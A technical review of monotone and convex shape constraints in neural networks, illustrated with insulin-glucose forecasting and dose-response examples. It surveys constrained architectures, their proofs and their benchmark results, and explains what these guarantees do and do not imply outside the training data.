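# Monotone and convex shape constraints in neural networks and their guarantees out of distribution

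## Response curves, shape constraints and inputs unlike the training data

A shape constraint is a requirement on how a model's output may change when one of its inputs changes. For example, predicted blood glucose should never rise when the insulin dose rises, and predicted injury to healthy tissue should never fall when the radiation dose rises. A neural network can fit past data closely and still violate such a constraint, so researchers build the constraint into the network, encourage it during training, or test for it afterwards. The constraint matters most for doses and patients unlike those in the training data, because the data do little to determine the curve there.

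Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, trained small networks on sensor and insulin-pump records from people with type 1 diabetes. Each network used half an hour of readings to predict glucose one hour ahead. In one patient's real trace, glucose had dropped from 81 to 43 mg/dL, far below the 70 mg/dL that marks hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), but one network forecast 181.4 mg/dL. When the researchers raised only the insulin delivered 15 minutes earlier, from 0.21 to 0.31 units, the forecast rose to 207.7 mg/dL, although more insulin should lower glucose.

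An artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically, can choose a dose by comparing the forecasts for several candidates. If it used this network, it might respond to low glucose by giving more insulin, and Kushner and colleagues warn that the result could be coma or death. The same wrong sign can also leave a patient with too little insulin. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two recurrent networks on one patient's records. The networks' errors on 60-minute forecasts were almost equal, at 33.2 and 33.5 mg/dL, but the slightly more accurate one had learned that insulin raises glucose. A simple dosing program then used each network to pick corrective doses in a simulated replay of five after-meal periods. The program never suggested a dose when it used the wrong-signed network.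 When it used the other network's 30-minute forecasts, time spent above 180 mg/dL fell from 39.1% to 19.3%. One patient and five meals are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that average error does not reveal whether a network has the wrong sign.

Larger comparisons suggest that forecasters often fail to predict the right response to insulin. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, changed only the background ("basal") insulin of simulated patients. Six of their seven trained forecasters predicted the right direction of change in fewer than 10% of cases. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, ran a similar test on real records from 25 people, adding a two-unit corrective dose ("bolus") when glucose was high. The median share of forecasts that fell or stayed the same was 71% for a convolutional network, 41% for a transformer, and 11% and 1% for two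 recurrent networks. On the records that included basal insulin, the recurrent network at 11% had the lowest 30- and 60-minute error of any model they tried.

### The shapes

A model $f(u, z)$ takes an input of interest $u$, such as a dose, and all its other inputs $z$. A response curve is the model's output as $u$ varies while $z$ stays fixed. Each patient at each moment has a different $z$ and so a different curve.

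A model is monotone in $u$ if no such curve ever moves in the wrong direction. For glucose and insulin the required direction is down:

$$u \le u' \;\Rightarrow\; f(u, z) \ge f(u', z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Reversing the last inequality gives the non-decreasing version. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of hospital readmission, where predicted risk should not fall as a patient's age rises.

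Few medical models should be monotone in everything. A partially monotone model is monotone in some chosen inputs and unrestricted in the others. A glucose forecast might have to fall with insulin $u$ and rise with carbohydrate $c$, while its dependence on the hour of the day, part of $z$, remains free:

$$u \le u' \text{ and } c \ge c' \;\Rightarrow\; f(u, c, z) \ge f(u', c', z).$$

Convexity concerns the slope. A convex curve has a slope that never falls as the input increases, so the curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points:

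$$f(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)u', z) \le \lambda f(u, z) + (1-\lambda) f(u', z), \quad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Suppose the risk of a side effect is 2%, 5% and 12% at 10, 20 and 30 mg. The middle value lies below 7%, the average of the outer two, as convexity requires. The slope of a concave curve never rises, so the middle value lies at or above the average. Pain relief of 20, 30 and 35 points at the same doses is concave, since 30 exceeds the average of 27.5. Neither property implies monotonicity or is implied by it. Risk of death plotted against blood potassium is roughly U-shaped, which is convex but not monotone. The S-shaped dose-response curve is monotone but, over its whole length, neither convex nor concave.

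All of these definitions compare two outputs of one model for one patient at one moment, with all other inputs equal. *The Application of Monotonicity Constraints to the Back Propagation Neural Network*, by Archer and Wang, is one of the earliest papers on the subject and includes the phrase "other things being equal". Other things are not equal between different moments in a medical record, because people and pumps give more insulin when glucose is high or rising. In Namazi and Shakeri's simulated records, each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher later. When they changed only the insulin, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. A forecasting model can fit the records well by learning the positive association, but a monotonicity constraint concerns only the effect of changing insulin alone.

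Holding the other inputs fixed also requires care when one input is computed from another. Many glucose models receive both the latest dose and the "insulin on board", an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. The dose cannot rise while that estimate stays fixed, so Zhang and colleagues changed both together in their tests. A constraint on the dose alone would still let the model respond wrongly to insulin on board.

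A constant function satisfies every one of these inequalities, so a test of the response's direction needs to be paired with a test of its size. DLinear, one of the forecasters that Namazi and Shakeri tested, predicts glucose from past glucose alone, so its response curve for insulin is exactly flat and therefore monotone. For basal changes, its error in the predicted effect was 52 mg/dL, the smallest of the seven trained models, because predicting no effect is closer to the truth than predicting an effect in the wrong direction. Yet DLinear gives the same forecast for every insulin plan, and its choices among nine basal plans carried more excess glucose risk than those of any other model.

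### Where each kind of constraint applies

A built-in constraint comes from the architecture, which lets the network compute only curves of the required shape, whatever weights it learns. The constraint therefore holds at every possible input, including doses that nobody has ever given.

With a penalty, training usually minimises prediction error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how much the network violates the shape constraint. A larger $\lambda$ penalises violations more heavily. The penalty acts only at the inputs where training evaluates it, normally the training examples. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) note in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that it therefore generalises poorly to out-of-distribution inputs.

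A verified constraint is a proof, obtained after training, that a network keeps the shape throughout a stated region of inputs. In the insulin study by Kushner and colleagues, for example, the region covered glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL and single doses of up to 5 units. The proof does not cover inputs outside that region. The attempt to prove the constraint may instead produce a counterexample inside the region, which is how the forecast of 207.7 was found.

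### Ways of being unlike the training data

The simplest kind of input unlike the training data is a value outside the training range. The largest insulin dose in Kushner and colleagues' data was 5.17 units, so a forecast for 8 units is an extrapolation regardless of the other inputs.

An input can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. In the same data, 98% of insulin values were below 0.1 units and only 6% of glucose values were in the hypoglycaemic range. Doses of 4 units and glucose values of 50 mg/dL both occur, but a careful patient does not take that dose at that glucose level. Checking each input against its own minimum and maximum would miss this. A stricter check uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Kushner and colleagues mention the hull as a rough estimate of where a network is valid.

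The convex hull of the training data can also include regions that contain no data. For example, glucose in a set of records might range from 40 to 400 mg/dL when no bolus is given, while every bolus, of up to 5 units, is given at 200 mg/dL or more. The hull excludes 4 units at 50 mg/dL but includes 2 units at 120 mg/dL, because that point lies above the line joining "no bolus at 40" to "5 units at 200". Yet none of the recorded boluses was given at a glucose level below 200 mg/dL.

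A new hospital or population is harder to detect, because every recorded value and combination of values may look ordinary. One unit of insulin lowers glucose much more in a small child than in a large adult. If body weight is not an input, a model trained on adults may receive readings from a child that exactly match an adult's, and no check on the inputs will reveal the difference.

### Three questions

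For a patient or dose unlike the training data, three questions need separate answers: whether the model's curve keeps the required shape, whether the true response has that shape, and whether the predicted number is right.

A mathematical proof can establish whether the response curve keeps its shape, so no new patient data are needed. A built-in constraint guarantees the shape for doses above the training range, unusual combinations of inputs and patients from a new hospital, because all of these are inputs to the same function.

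Whether a shape constraint is true usually depends on the body and the treatment, but occasionally it follows from a definition. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses a monotone network for cumulative incidence, the probability that an event has happened by a given time, which cannot fall over time in any population. No definition guarantees that more of a drug always helps. In either case, checking whether the predicted values are accurate requires outcomes measured at the inputs concerned.

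A hypothetical example shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose researchers have data on a drug for doses up to 40 mg and fit a model whose predicted chance of relief is constrained to be increasing and concave in dose. The fitted curve is $f(u) = 0.9u/(u+20)$, where $u$ is the dose in mg. Suppose also that above 40 mg the drug's side effects begin to cancel its benefit.

| Dose (mg) | Predicted chance of relief | True chance of relief |
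|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 45% | 45% |
| 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 80 | 72% | 50% |
| 120 | 77% | 35% |

The curve still satisfies its shape constraint at 80 and 120 mg, but the true response doesn't have that shape there, and the predictions are 22 and 42 percentage points too high. Neither error can be detected from the fit at the three lower doses, and a program that picks the dose with the highest predicted relief would choose the largest dose available.

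A prediction can be wrong even when the shape constraint is correct. If real relief levelled off at 62%, the monotone constraint would be correct, but the prediction at 120 mg would still be 15 points too high. Predictions can also be too low. Sartor and colleagues plot a monotone network of an older design that flattens out beyond its training data while the trend it should follow keeps rising.

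### From isotonic regression to monotone networks

Statisticians imposed monotone shapes long before anyone trained a network to have one. Salim and colleagues trace the idea to isotonic regression, which takes observations in order of dose and finds the fitted values $\hat{y}_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}_1 \le \hat{y}_2 \le \dots \le \hat{y}_n.$$

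Isotonic regression assumes that the response never falls as the dose rises. If four increasing doses produce responses of 10, 30, 20 and 40, the middle two are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 10, 25, 25 and 40. It assumes nothing else about the curve, so it gives no estimate above the highest dose observed.

The method also works poorly with many inputs. It can compare two patients on dose alone only if they match on every non-monotone input, and *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) points out that such matches are unlikely. A network shares its weights across all patients, so it does not need these matches.

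*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) credits Archer and Wang with "perhaps the earliest" monotone network. Their working paper probably dates from June 1990, and the journal version, *Application of the Back Propagation Neural Network Algorithm with Monotonicity Constraints*, appeared in 1993. They wanted to make the boundaries that networks drew between classes less erratic when samples were small and noisy, as in deciding who should get credit. Their network started out monotone, and whenever a training example would have pushed the weights into violating monotonicity, the algorithm reduced the learning rate for that example. In a simulation with 40 points, Archer and Wang classified 90% correctly, compared with 82.5% for a linear method. They had used those same points to prepare the training set, so the comparison is little evidence of accuracy on new cases.

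Penalties and exact constraints both took shape later in the decade. Joseph Sill and Yaser Abu-Mostafa's "monotonicity hints" of 1996 added a term for monotonicity error to the training objective. A year later Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, objected that this method was only approximate and could be expensive to compute, and proposed a network that was monotone by its very formula. Sill believed it to be the first such model in the academic literature, apparently unaware of Archer and Wang. (Proofs about networks already trained came much later; *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) cites two examples, both from 2020.)

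Sill tested the network on predicting the credit ratings of 196 corporate bonds from ten financial ratios. Across 200 random splits of the data, the best monotone network had a test error of 3.43, compared with 3.77 for the best ordinary network and 4.09 for a linear model. The constraint improved predictions for unseen bonds from the same collection, but random splits do not test performance on bonds of a different kind.

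The firm that supplied the data had not disclosed what the ten ratios meant, so Sill could not know which should raise a rating and which should lower it. He took the directions from the signs of the coefficients in a linear model fitted to the training data. This was reasonable for bonds, but in insulin records higher doses accompany higher glucose, so the same procedure could produce a model in which predicted glucose rises with insulin dose. The constraint would then guarantee this error for every patient and dose.

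## Networks built to be monotone

The oldest way to guarantee monotonicity is to allow no negative weights, a technique that Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace to Archer and Wang. A feed-forward network works in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and passes the result through a fixed curve $\sigma$, the activation:

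$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)} + b^{(\ell)}\right).$$

If all entries of every weight matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ are nonnegative and $\sigma$ is nondecreasing, the output is nondecreasing in each input. The biases $b^{(\ell)}$ may have either sign.

The proof goes layer by layer, as in the appendix of *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026). Suppose two inputs satisfy $x \le x'$ in every entry, and that $h^{(\ell)}(x) \le h^{(\ell)}(x')$ in every entry at some layer $\ell$. Multiplying both sides by non-negative weights and summing, adding the same bias to both sides, and applying $\sigma$ all preserve the order, so the inequality also holds at the next layer. Since it holds at layer zero by assumption, it holds at the output.

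This proof does not use the training data, the size of $x$ or anything about the weights except their sign, so the guarantee holds at any dose, even if the network is badly trained.

Ordinary gradient descent can still train these networks. The optimiser adjusts unrestricted parameters $v$, and the network uses $|v|$, $v^2$ or $e^v$ as its weights, which keeps them non-negative.

### A network with two neurons

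Suppose a network predicts how far glucose will fall, in mg/dL, from the insulin dose $u$ in units. It has two hidden neurons with the most common modern activation, ReLU, which is $\max(0, s)$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, u - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2u - 6), \qquad f(u) = 10\,h_1 + w\,h_2.$$

| Dose (units) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Predicted fall, $w = 5$ | Predicted fall, $w = -15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
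| 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 60 | −20 |

If no training dose exceeds 3 units, $h_2$ is zero for every training example and $w$ has no effect on the training error. An unconstrained network could keep a random starting value of $w = -15$, and would then predict that 5 units raise glucose by 20 mg/dL. The constraint rules this out but doesn't determine which permitted value $w$ takes. Networks with $w = 0$ and $w = 50$ fit the training data equally well, but at 5 units the first predicts a fall of 40 mg/dL and the second a fall of 240 mg/dL.

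### Constraining only some inputs

Runje and Shankaranarayana label each input $1$ if the output should rise with it, $-1$ if the output should fall and $0$ if the direction is free. In the first layer, the weights on an input are non-negative, non-positive or unrestricted, depending on its label. All later layers use non-negative weights. The proof still holds with free inputs $z$ because, when the dose changes and $z$ stays fixed, its contribution to each first-layer sum does not change, so it acts as part of the bias.

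Narayan and Zhao point out in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* that constraining even one input this way removes the negative weights from every hidden layer, which makes the network much less flexible in the other inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana therefore offer a second layout, in which an unrestricted network of any kind processes the free inputs and passes its results to the monotone part. *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2024) repeats this separation at every layer. Information can flow from the free inputs into the monotone path but not back, because the guarantee would be lost if a constrained input such as the dose could enter the unrestricted part.

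### Why ReLU gives only convex curves

In the table above, the slope of the monotone curve rises from 0 to 10 to 20 mg/dL per unit. It can never decrease, because each ReLU neuron with a positive output weight can only add slope as the dose rises. Adding layers doesn't remove this limit, because a non-negative sum of convex functions is convex, and so is a non-decreasing convex function of a convex function. A network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations can therefore represent only convex functions.

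Runje and Shankaranarayana illustrate this with the curve $x^3$ between −1 and 1, which is concave on the left half and convex on the right. Their constrained ReLU network could not fit the concave half, and increasing the number of hidden neurons from 2 to 32 did not significantly improve the fit.

This is a serious restriction in medicine because many dose responses level off. In the earlier example, pain relief was 20, 30 and 35 points at 10, 20 and 30 mg. The convex curve with the smallest squared error is a straight line through 20.8, 28.3 and 35.8 at those doses. It fits each value to within 2 points, but the slope of a convex curve can't decrease as the dose rises, so the prediction at 60 mg must be at least 58.3.

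Older networks avoided the problem with S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid, which are convex on one side and concave on the other. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that sigmoid networks with positive weights can approximate any continuous monotone function of $k$ inputs on a closed, bounded region, using at most $k$ hidden layers. But these networks are hard to train. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their non-negative weighted sums are positive and often large. This puts the next layer's sigmoids on their flat upper part, where the gradient nearly vanishes and learning slows. In untrained networks 128 neurons wide, Sartor and colleagues measured an average gradient of 0.0019 with four layers and 0.00099 with ten. With ReLU and non-negative weights, the gradient instead grew from 3.54 to 3,311 over the same increase in depth.

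### Three ways to restore the missing curves

Sill's network of 1997 uses no activation function in the usual sense. It computes many linear functions with non-negative weights, takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum across groups:

$$f(x) = \min_k \max_j \left(w_{kj} \cdot x + b_{kj}\right), \qquad w_{kj} \ge 0.$$

Every linear piece is non-decreasing, and so are maxima and minima of non-decreasing functions. Taking a minimum also allows the slope to fall. For instance, $\min(10 + u,\; 20 + 0.5u)$ passes through the three pain-relief values. But only one linear piece determines the output at any given input, so each training example adjusts only that piece. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe min-max networks as very difficult to train and unused in practice. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, a recent smoothed version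 fixes this.

Runje and Shankaranarayana themselves keep the ordinary layered network and change the activations. From a convex activation $\sigma$ they build its point reflection,

$$\hat\sigma(s) = -\sigma(-s),$$

which for ReLU is $\min(0, s)$. This still never decreases, but it is concave. They also build a bounded activation from the two, which for ReLU simply limits $s$ to the range from −1 to 1. Each layer applies the original activation to some neurons, the reflection to others and the bounded one to the rest, in proportions that the designer chooses. With only convex activations a layer is convex, and with only concave ones it is concave, which is useful when the designer wants that shape as well.

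Two reflected neurons are enough for the pain-relief data:

$$f(u) = 35 + 0.5\,\hat\sigma(u - 20) + 0.5\,\hat\sigma(u - 30).$$

This gives 20, 30 and 35, the same values as the min-max formula. At 60 mg the min-max formula gives 50 and this one gives 35, so two monotone networks can agree on every observation and still differ widely above the highest observed dose.

Sartor and colleagues showed that the activation does not need to be bounded. Their theorem concerns activations that saturate, meaning they approach a finite limit on at least one side. ReLU saturates on the left, and its reflection saturates on the right. A network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points if its activations are non-decreasing and alternate between saturating on the left and on the right.

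The proof builds the function out of steps. With one input, ReLU applied to a reflected ReLU already makes a step:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + \min(0, \alpha u)\right) = \begin{cases} 0 & u \le -1/\alpha \\ 1 & u \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

with a ramp in between that becomes steeper as $\alpha$ grows. With several inputs, sort the data points so that their target values satisfy $f(x_1) \le \dots \le f(x_n)$. The first hidden layer cuts the input space along flat boundaries, and the second combines the pieces into regions. The third has one neuron per data point $x_i$, which is on at the data points from $x_i$ upwards in the ordering and off at the earlier ones. The output layer then gives neuron $i$ the weight $f(x_i) - f(x_{i-1})$, which the sorting makes non-negative. For pain relief the result is a staircase that starts at 20, gains 10 by the second dose and 5 more by the third.

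A layer with non-positive weights reverses order, so two in a row preserve it. A ReLU between two such layers is equivalent to a reflected ReLU between two layers with non-negative weights. A four-layer network with non-positive weights and plain ReLU can therefore approximate any monotone function, although the same network with non-negative weights could produce only convex ones.

The layer that Sartor and colleagues finally recommend accepts weights of either sign. It splits the weight matrix into its positive entries $W^+$ and its negative entries $W^-$ and computes

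$$\hat f(x) = W^+ \sigma(x) + W^- \sigma(-x) + b.$$

The first term rises with $x$. The second does too, because $\sigma(-x)$ falls as $x$ rises and is multiplied by a negative weight. Since the weights need no constraint, training can start from the usual random values. The average gradient in the test above was 0.010 with four layers and 1.259 with ten.

### Integrals, slope bounds and lattices

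A function whose slope is positive everywhere must increase. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a network to model the slope and then integrate it:

$$F(u, z) = \beta(z) + \int_0^u q(t, z)\,dt, \qquad q > 0.$$

Here $q$ is a network with ordinary weights whose last activation makes its output positive, and $\beta$ is another network that sets the starting level. The other inputs $z$ enter both networks without restriction, so partial monotonicity does not reduce flexibility in $z$. The method requires more computation because each prediction evaluates $q$ at many values of $t$, and more values are needed when $q$ changes more abruptly. Wehenkel and Louppe designed the method for modelling probability distributions, which needs invertible functions, and tested it on that task, not on dose responses.

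Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start from a Lipschitz bound, a cap on how fast the output can change. They train a network $g$ that satisfies

$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le \lambda \sum_i |x_i - y_i|,$$

so its slope in any single input lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Adding $\lambda x_i$ for each input $i$ in the set $I$ that should be monotone then removes every negative slope:

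$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} x_i, \qquad 0 \le \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \le 2\lambda \quad \text{for } i \in I.$$

Rescaling the weight matrices during training enforces the cap by keeping the product of their norms at or below $\lambda$. GroupSort, which sorts its inputs in small groups, replaces ReLU because ReLU networks under such a cap cannot represent even $|x|$.

Kim and Lee warn that the network can't learn a relationship steeper than its bound. With $\lambda = 20$ mg/dL per unit of insulin, the predicted fall in glucose could never exceed 40 mg/dL per unit, even for a small child in whom one unit lowers glucose by more than that.

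Kitouni and colleagues developed this design for LHCb, an experiment at CERN whose software decides in real time which particle collisions to record. The particles of interest travel a measurable distance before they decay. In the training data, however, very large distances came mostly from background events, so an unconstrained network learned to reject them. That was the best policy for the training sample, but an unexpectedly long-lived particle might be a discovery. LHCb's physicists therefore required that the network's score never fall as the distance grows, despite the pattern in the training data, because they cared about events too rare to appear there.

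Calibrated lattices, which Narayan and Zhao describe, are closer to a look-up table than to a layered network. A calibrator first maps each input through a curve of straight segments, defined by its heights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ at chosen points called knots. Monotonicity is then just $\theta_1 \le \theta_2 \le \dots \le \theta_K$, and a similar inequality on the differences expresses diminishing returns. A lattice combines the calibrated inputs by interpolating between values stored at the corners of a box. With two inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

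$$l(x_1, x_2) = (1-x_2)\left[\theta_1 + x_1(\theta_3 - \theta_1)\right] + x_2\left[\theta_2 + x_1(\theta_4 - \theta_2)\right].$$

The slope in $x_1$ is $(1-x_2)(\theta_3 - \theta_1) + x_2(\theta_4 - \theta_2)$, so the conditions $\theta_3 \ge \theta_1$ and $\theta_4 \ge \theta_2$ make the output monotone in $x_1$ at every value of $x_2$, without requiring monotonicity in $x_2$. After each training step, the software moves the parameters to the nearest values that satisfy the inequalities. The number of corners doubles with each added input, so larger models average or stack many small lattices.

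Lattices cover a bounded range of inputs and clip values outside it, replacing any value above the maximum with the maximum. If the last knot for dose is at 40 mg, the model returns the same prediction for 40, 80 and 400 mg. It stays monotone beyond the range, but only because its response is flat there.

### Accuracy on the standard benchmarks

Sartor and colleagues compared most of these designs on five public datasets, used to predict reoffending (COMPAS), loan default, heart disease, the number of comments on a blog post and the fuel economy of cars. Each dataset has a few inputs with a required direction, from 8 of 280 for the blog data to 3 of 7 for the cars. The Lipschitz entry is the later version of that design, from *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023). The first three columns give accuracy and the last two give error.

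| Design | COMPAS | Loan default | Heart disease | Blog comments | Fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Reflected activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Lipschitz bound plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 0.160 | 7.58 |
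| Separate monotone path (Kim and Lee) | 69.3% | 65.0% | 88% | 0.150 | 7.44 |
| Weights of either sign (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.34 |

The newest design in the table is best or tied for best in every column, but most margins are small. On COMPAS and loan default, the oldest design comes within 0.2 percentage points of it. Results can differ by more than that between laboratories. Runje and Shankaranarayana had reported 67.3% on COMPAS for non-negative weights, two points below the table's figure for nominally the same method. The table also repeats their own results, which average the best five of ten runs. The poor results of min-max networks look more reliable, since *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) also finds that the designs of Runje and Shankaranarayana and of Kim and Lee outperform them in several tests.

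The comparison includes no unconstrained neural network, so it doesn't measure how much the constraint helps or hurts. It also doesn't test inputs outside the training range.

A newer design has not clearly improved on these results. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, place a learned curve on every connection between neurons, where an ordinary network has a single weight. Each curve is a spline, a smooth join of polynomial pieces, and it increases if its coefficients increase. The network guarantees this by starting from an arbitrary number and adding positive steps:

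$$\gamma^{(k)} = \omega^{(1)} + \sum_{t=2}^{k} e^{\omega^{(t)}}.$$

Krasnov and colleagues report 69.6% on COMPAS, 65.49% on loan default and 89.6% on heart disease, with errors of 0.154 on blog comments and 6.7 ± 4.2 on fuel economy. They claim only that these results are competitive, and the figures are not directly comparable with the table because they used 21 different splits of each dataset. The design is attractive because a user can plot and inspect each curve.

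They compared constrained and unconstrained versions of their network on artificial monotone functions with values between 0 and 1. With two inputs, the mean squared error was 0.01 for the constrained version and 0.02 for the unconstrained one. With six inputs, the errors were 0.05 and 16,063. An error that large means the unconstrained network failed outright, so the gap is weak evidence of what the constraint adds to a network that trains normally.

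Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) introduce another monotone architecture, the Max-Monotone Network, in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. They use it to prove that systems such as traffic networks never enter an unsafe state, rather than to make predictions from patient or customer records.

### What approximation theorems promise

Most of these designs come with a universal approximation theorem. Let $K$ be a closed and bounded region of inputs, such as doses from 0 to 40 mg, and let $f$ be any continuous monotone function on $K$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the theorem says, some network $N$ of the given design satisfies

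$$|N(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in K.$$

Runje and Shankaranarayana's theorem allows up to as many layers as there are inputs, while Sartor and colleagues' theorem needs only four. For the Lipschitz design, $f$ must also respect the slope limits.

Monotonicity helps explain why such theorems hold. Suppose a monotone network matches the true monotone curve at two doses, with relief of 20 at 10 mg and 30 at 20 mg. At 15 mg, both the network and the truth must lie between 20 and 30, so they differ by at most 10. Matching the truth at more doses tightens this bound at the doses in between. Above the highest matched dose, monotonicity sets a lower limit on relief but no upper one, so the argument no longer bounds the error.

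The theorem guarantees nothing about a network's behaviour outside $K$. A sigmoid network and a network of the kind Sartor and colleagues recommend can both come within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on $K$, but only the sigmoid network must eventually level off. Choosing a larger $K$, say from 0 to 400 mg, doesn't solve the problem. The theorem then guarantees that some network is close to the true curve up to 400 mg, but not that training on doses up to 40 mg would find it. Even inside $K$, the theorem only establishes that a good network exists. Whether training reaches it depends on the optimiser and the data, as the history of the min-max and sigmoid designs shows.

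### Preprocessing, clipping and rounding

The proofs apply to the network's formula, but the prediction for a patient also depends on the software around it. Most routine processing does not break the guarantee. Standardising a dose, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive spread, preserves order. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* reports that its monotone risk score kept its guarantee when standard methods filled in missing values and when dropout switched off random neurons to estimate uncertainty. Networks with non-negative weights also stay monotone under dropout, because removing some weights leaves the rest non-negative.

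Other common components, such as batch normalisation, can break the guarantee. Batch normalisation multiplies each signal by a learned factor, and a negative factor reverses the signal's direction, so Sartor and colleagues note that a monotone network would have to force the factor to be non-negative. Inputs that change together cause a different problem. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a network whose output must rise with both $x_1$ and $x_2$, when $x_2 = -x_1$ in all the data. The network obeys the constraint when $x_1$ changes alone, but $x_1$ never does, and they warn that the results will be unwanted.

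Some designs also guarantee the shape only within a fixed range of inputs. Krasnov and colleagues define their network, and its monotonicity, for inputs between −1 and 1. The building blocks of a spline are zero outside its knots, so a curve that has risen to a positive value can drop back towards zero beyond them. Read literally, the formula that Narayan and Zhao give for a calibrator also returns zero above the last knot. In such models the guarantee for extreme doses depends on the clipping step, so removing that step to let the model extrapolate would also remove the guarantee. Similarly, the version of the integral design in the software library Zuko is guaranteed to be invertible only for inputs between −10 and 10, according to its documentation.

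The integral design has a further weakness. Software can only approximate the integral, so the computed curve can fall where the exact one rises. Suppose the slope network gives $q = 1$, $5$ and $1$ at doses 0, 1 and 2. A crude rule that multiplies each dose by the average of $q$ at dose 0 and at that dose gives 3 at dose 1 but 2 at dose 2. Wehenkel and Louppe use a much more accurate rule with more evaluation points, which makes such errors small but doesn't exclude them for every $q$.

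Rounding matters less. Computers round each result to the nearest number they can store, which never reverses the order of two numbers. A network with non-negative weights and ReLU therefore stays exactly monotone if the computer adds its terms in the same order each time, though a very small increase in dose may not change the output. In the Lipschitz design, however, a rise in the linear term can almost exactly cancel a fall in $g$, and rounding can then leave a tiny decrease in the last digits of the output.

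## Networks built to be convex or concave

A network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations is convex, but it is also non-decreasing in every input. It therefore cannot represent a U-shaped curve such as risk of death against blood potassium. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, dropped the monotonicity and kept the convexity by connecting the input $x$ directly to every layer:

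$$h^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)} + D^{(\ell)} x + b^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad h^{(0)} = 0.$$

The weights $W^{(\ell)}$ between hidden layers must be non-negative, and $\sigma$ must be convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU is. The direct weights $D^{(\ell)}$ and the biases may have either sign.

One hidden layer is enough for a U shape. With invented numbers, let the risk in per cent at a potassium level of $u$ mmol/L be

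$$f(u) = 2 + 10\max(0,\, 4-u) + 8\max(0,\, u-5).$$

The direct weights are $-1$ and $1$, and the weights 10 and 8 on the hidden neurons are positive. The risk is 12% at 3 mmol/L, 2% between 4 and 5, and 10% at 6.

The proof of convexity again goes layer by layer. Suppose every entry of $h^{(\ell)}$ is convex in $x$, which is trivially true of $h^{(0)}$. Their non-negative weighted sum is then convex too. The direct term is a straight line, whose slope never changes, so adding it cannot make a rising slope fall, whatever its sign. The whole sum $s(x)$ inside the activation is therefore convex. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

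$$\sigma\left(s\left(\tfrac{x+x'}{2}\right)\right) \le \sigma\left(\tfrac{s(x)+s(x')}{2}\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(s(x)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(s(x')).$$

The first inequality holds because $s$ is convex and $\sigma$ never decreases, and the second holds because $\sigma$ is convex. The same argument works for any other point between $x$ and $x'$, so the next layer is convex too. Like the monotonicity guarantee, this one holds at every dose.

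Ordinary networks do not need the direct connections, because a later layer can recover the input from hidden neurons, for example as $x = \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$. That formula uses a negative weight between layers, which the convex network cannot have.

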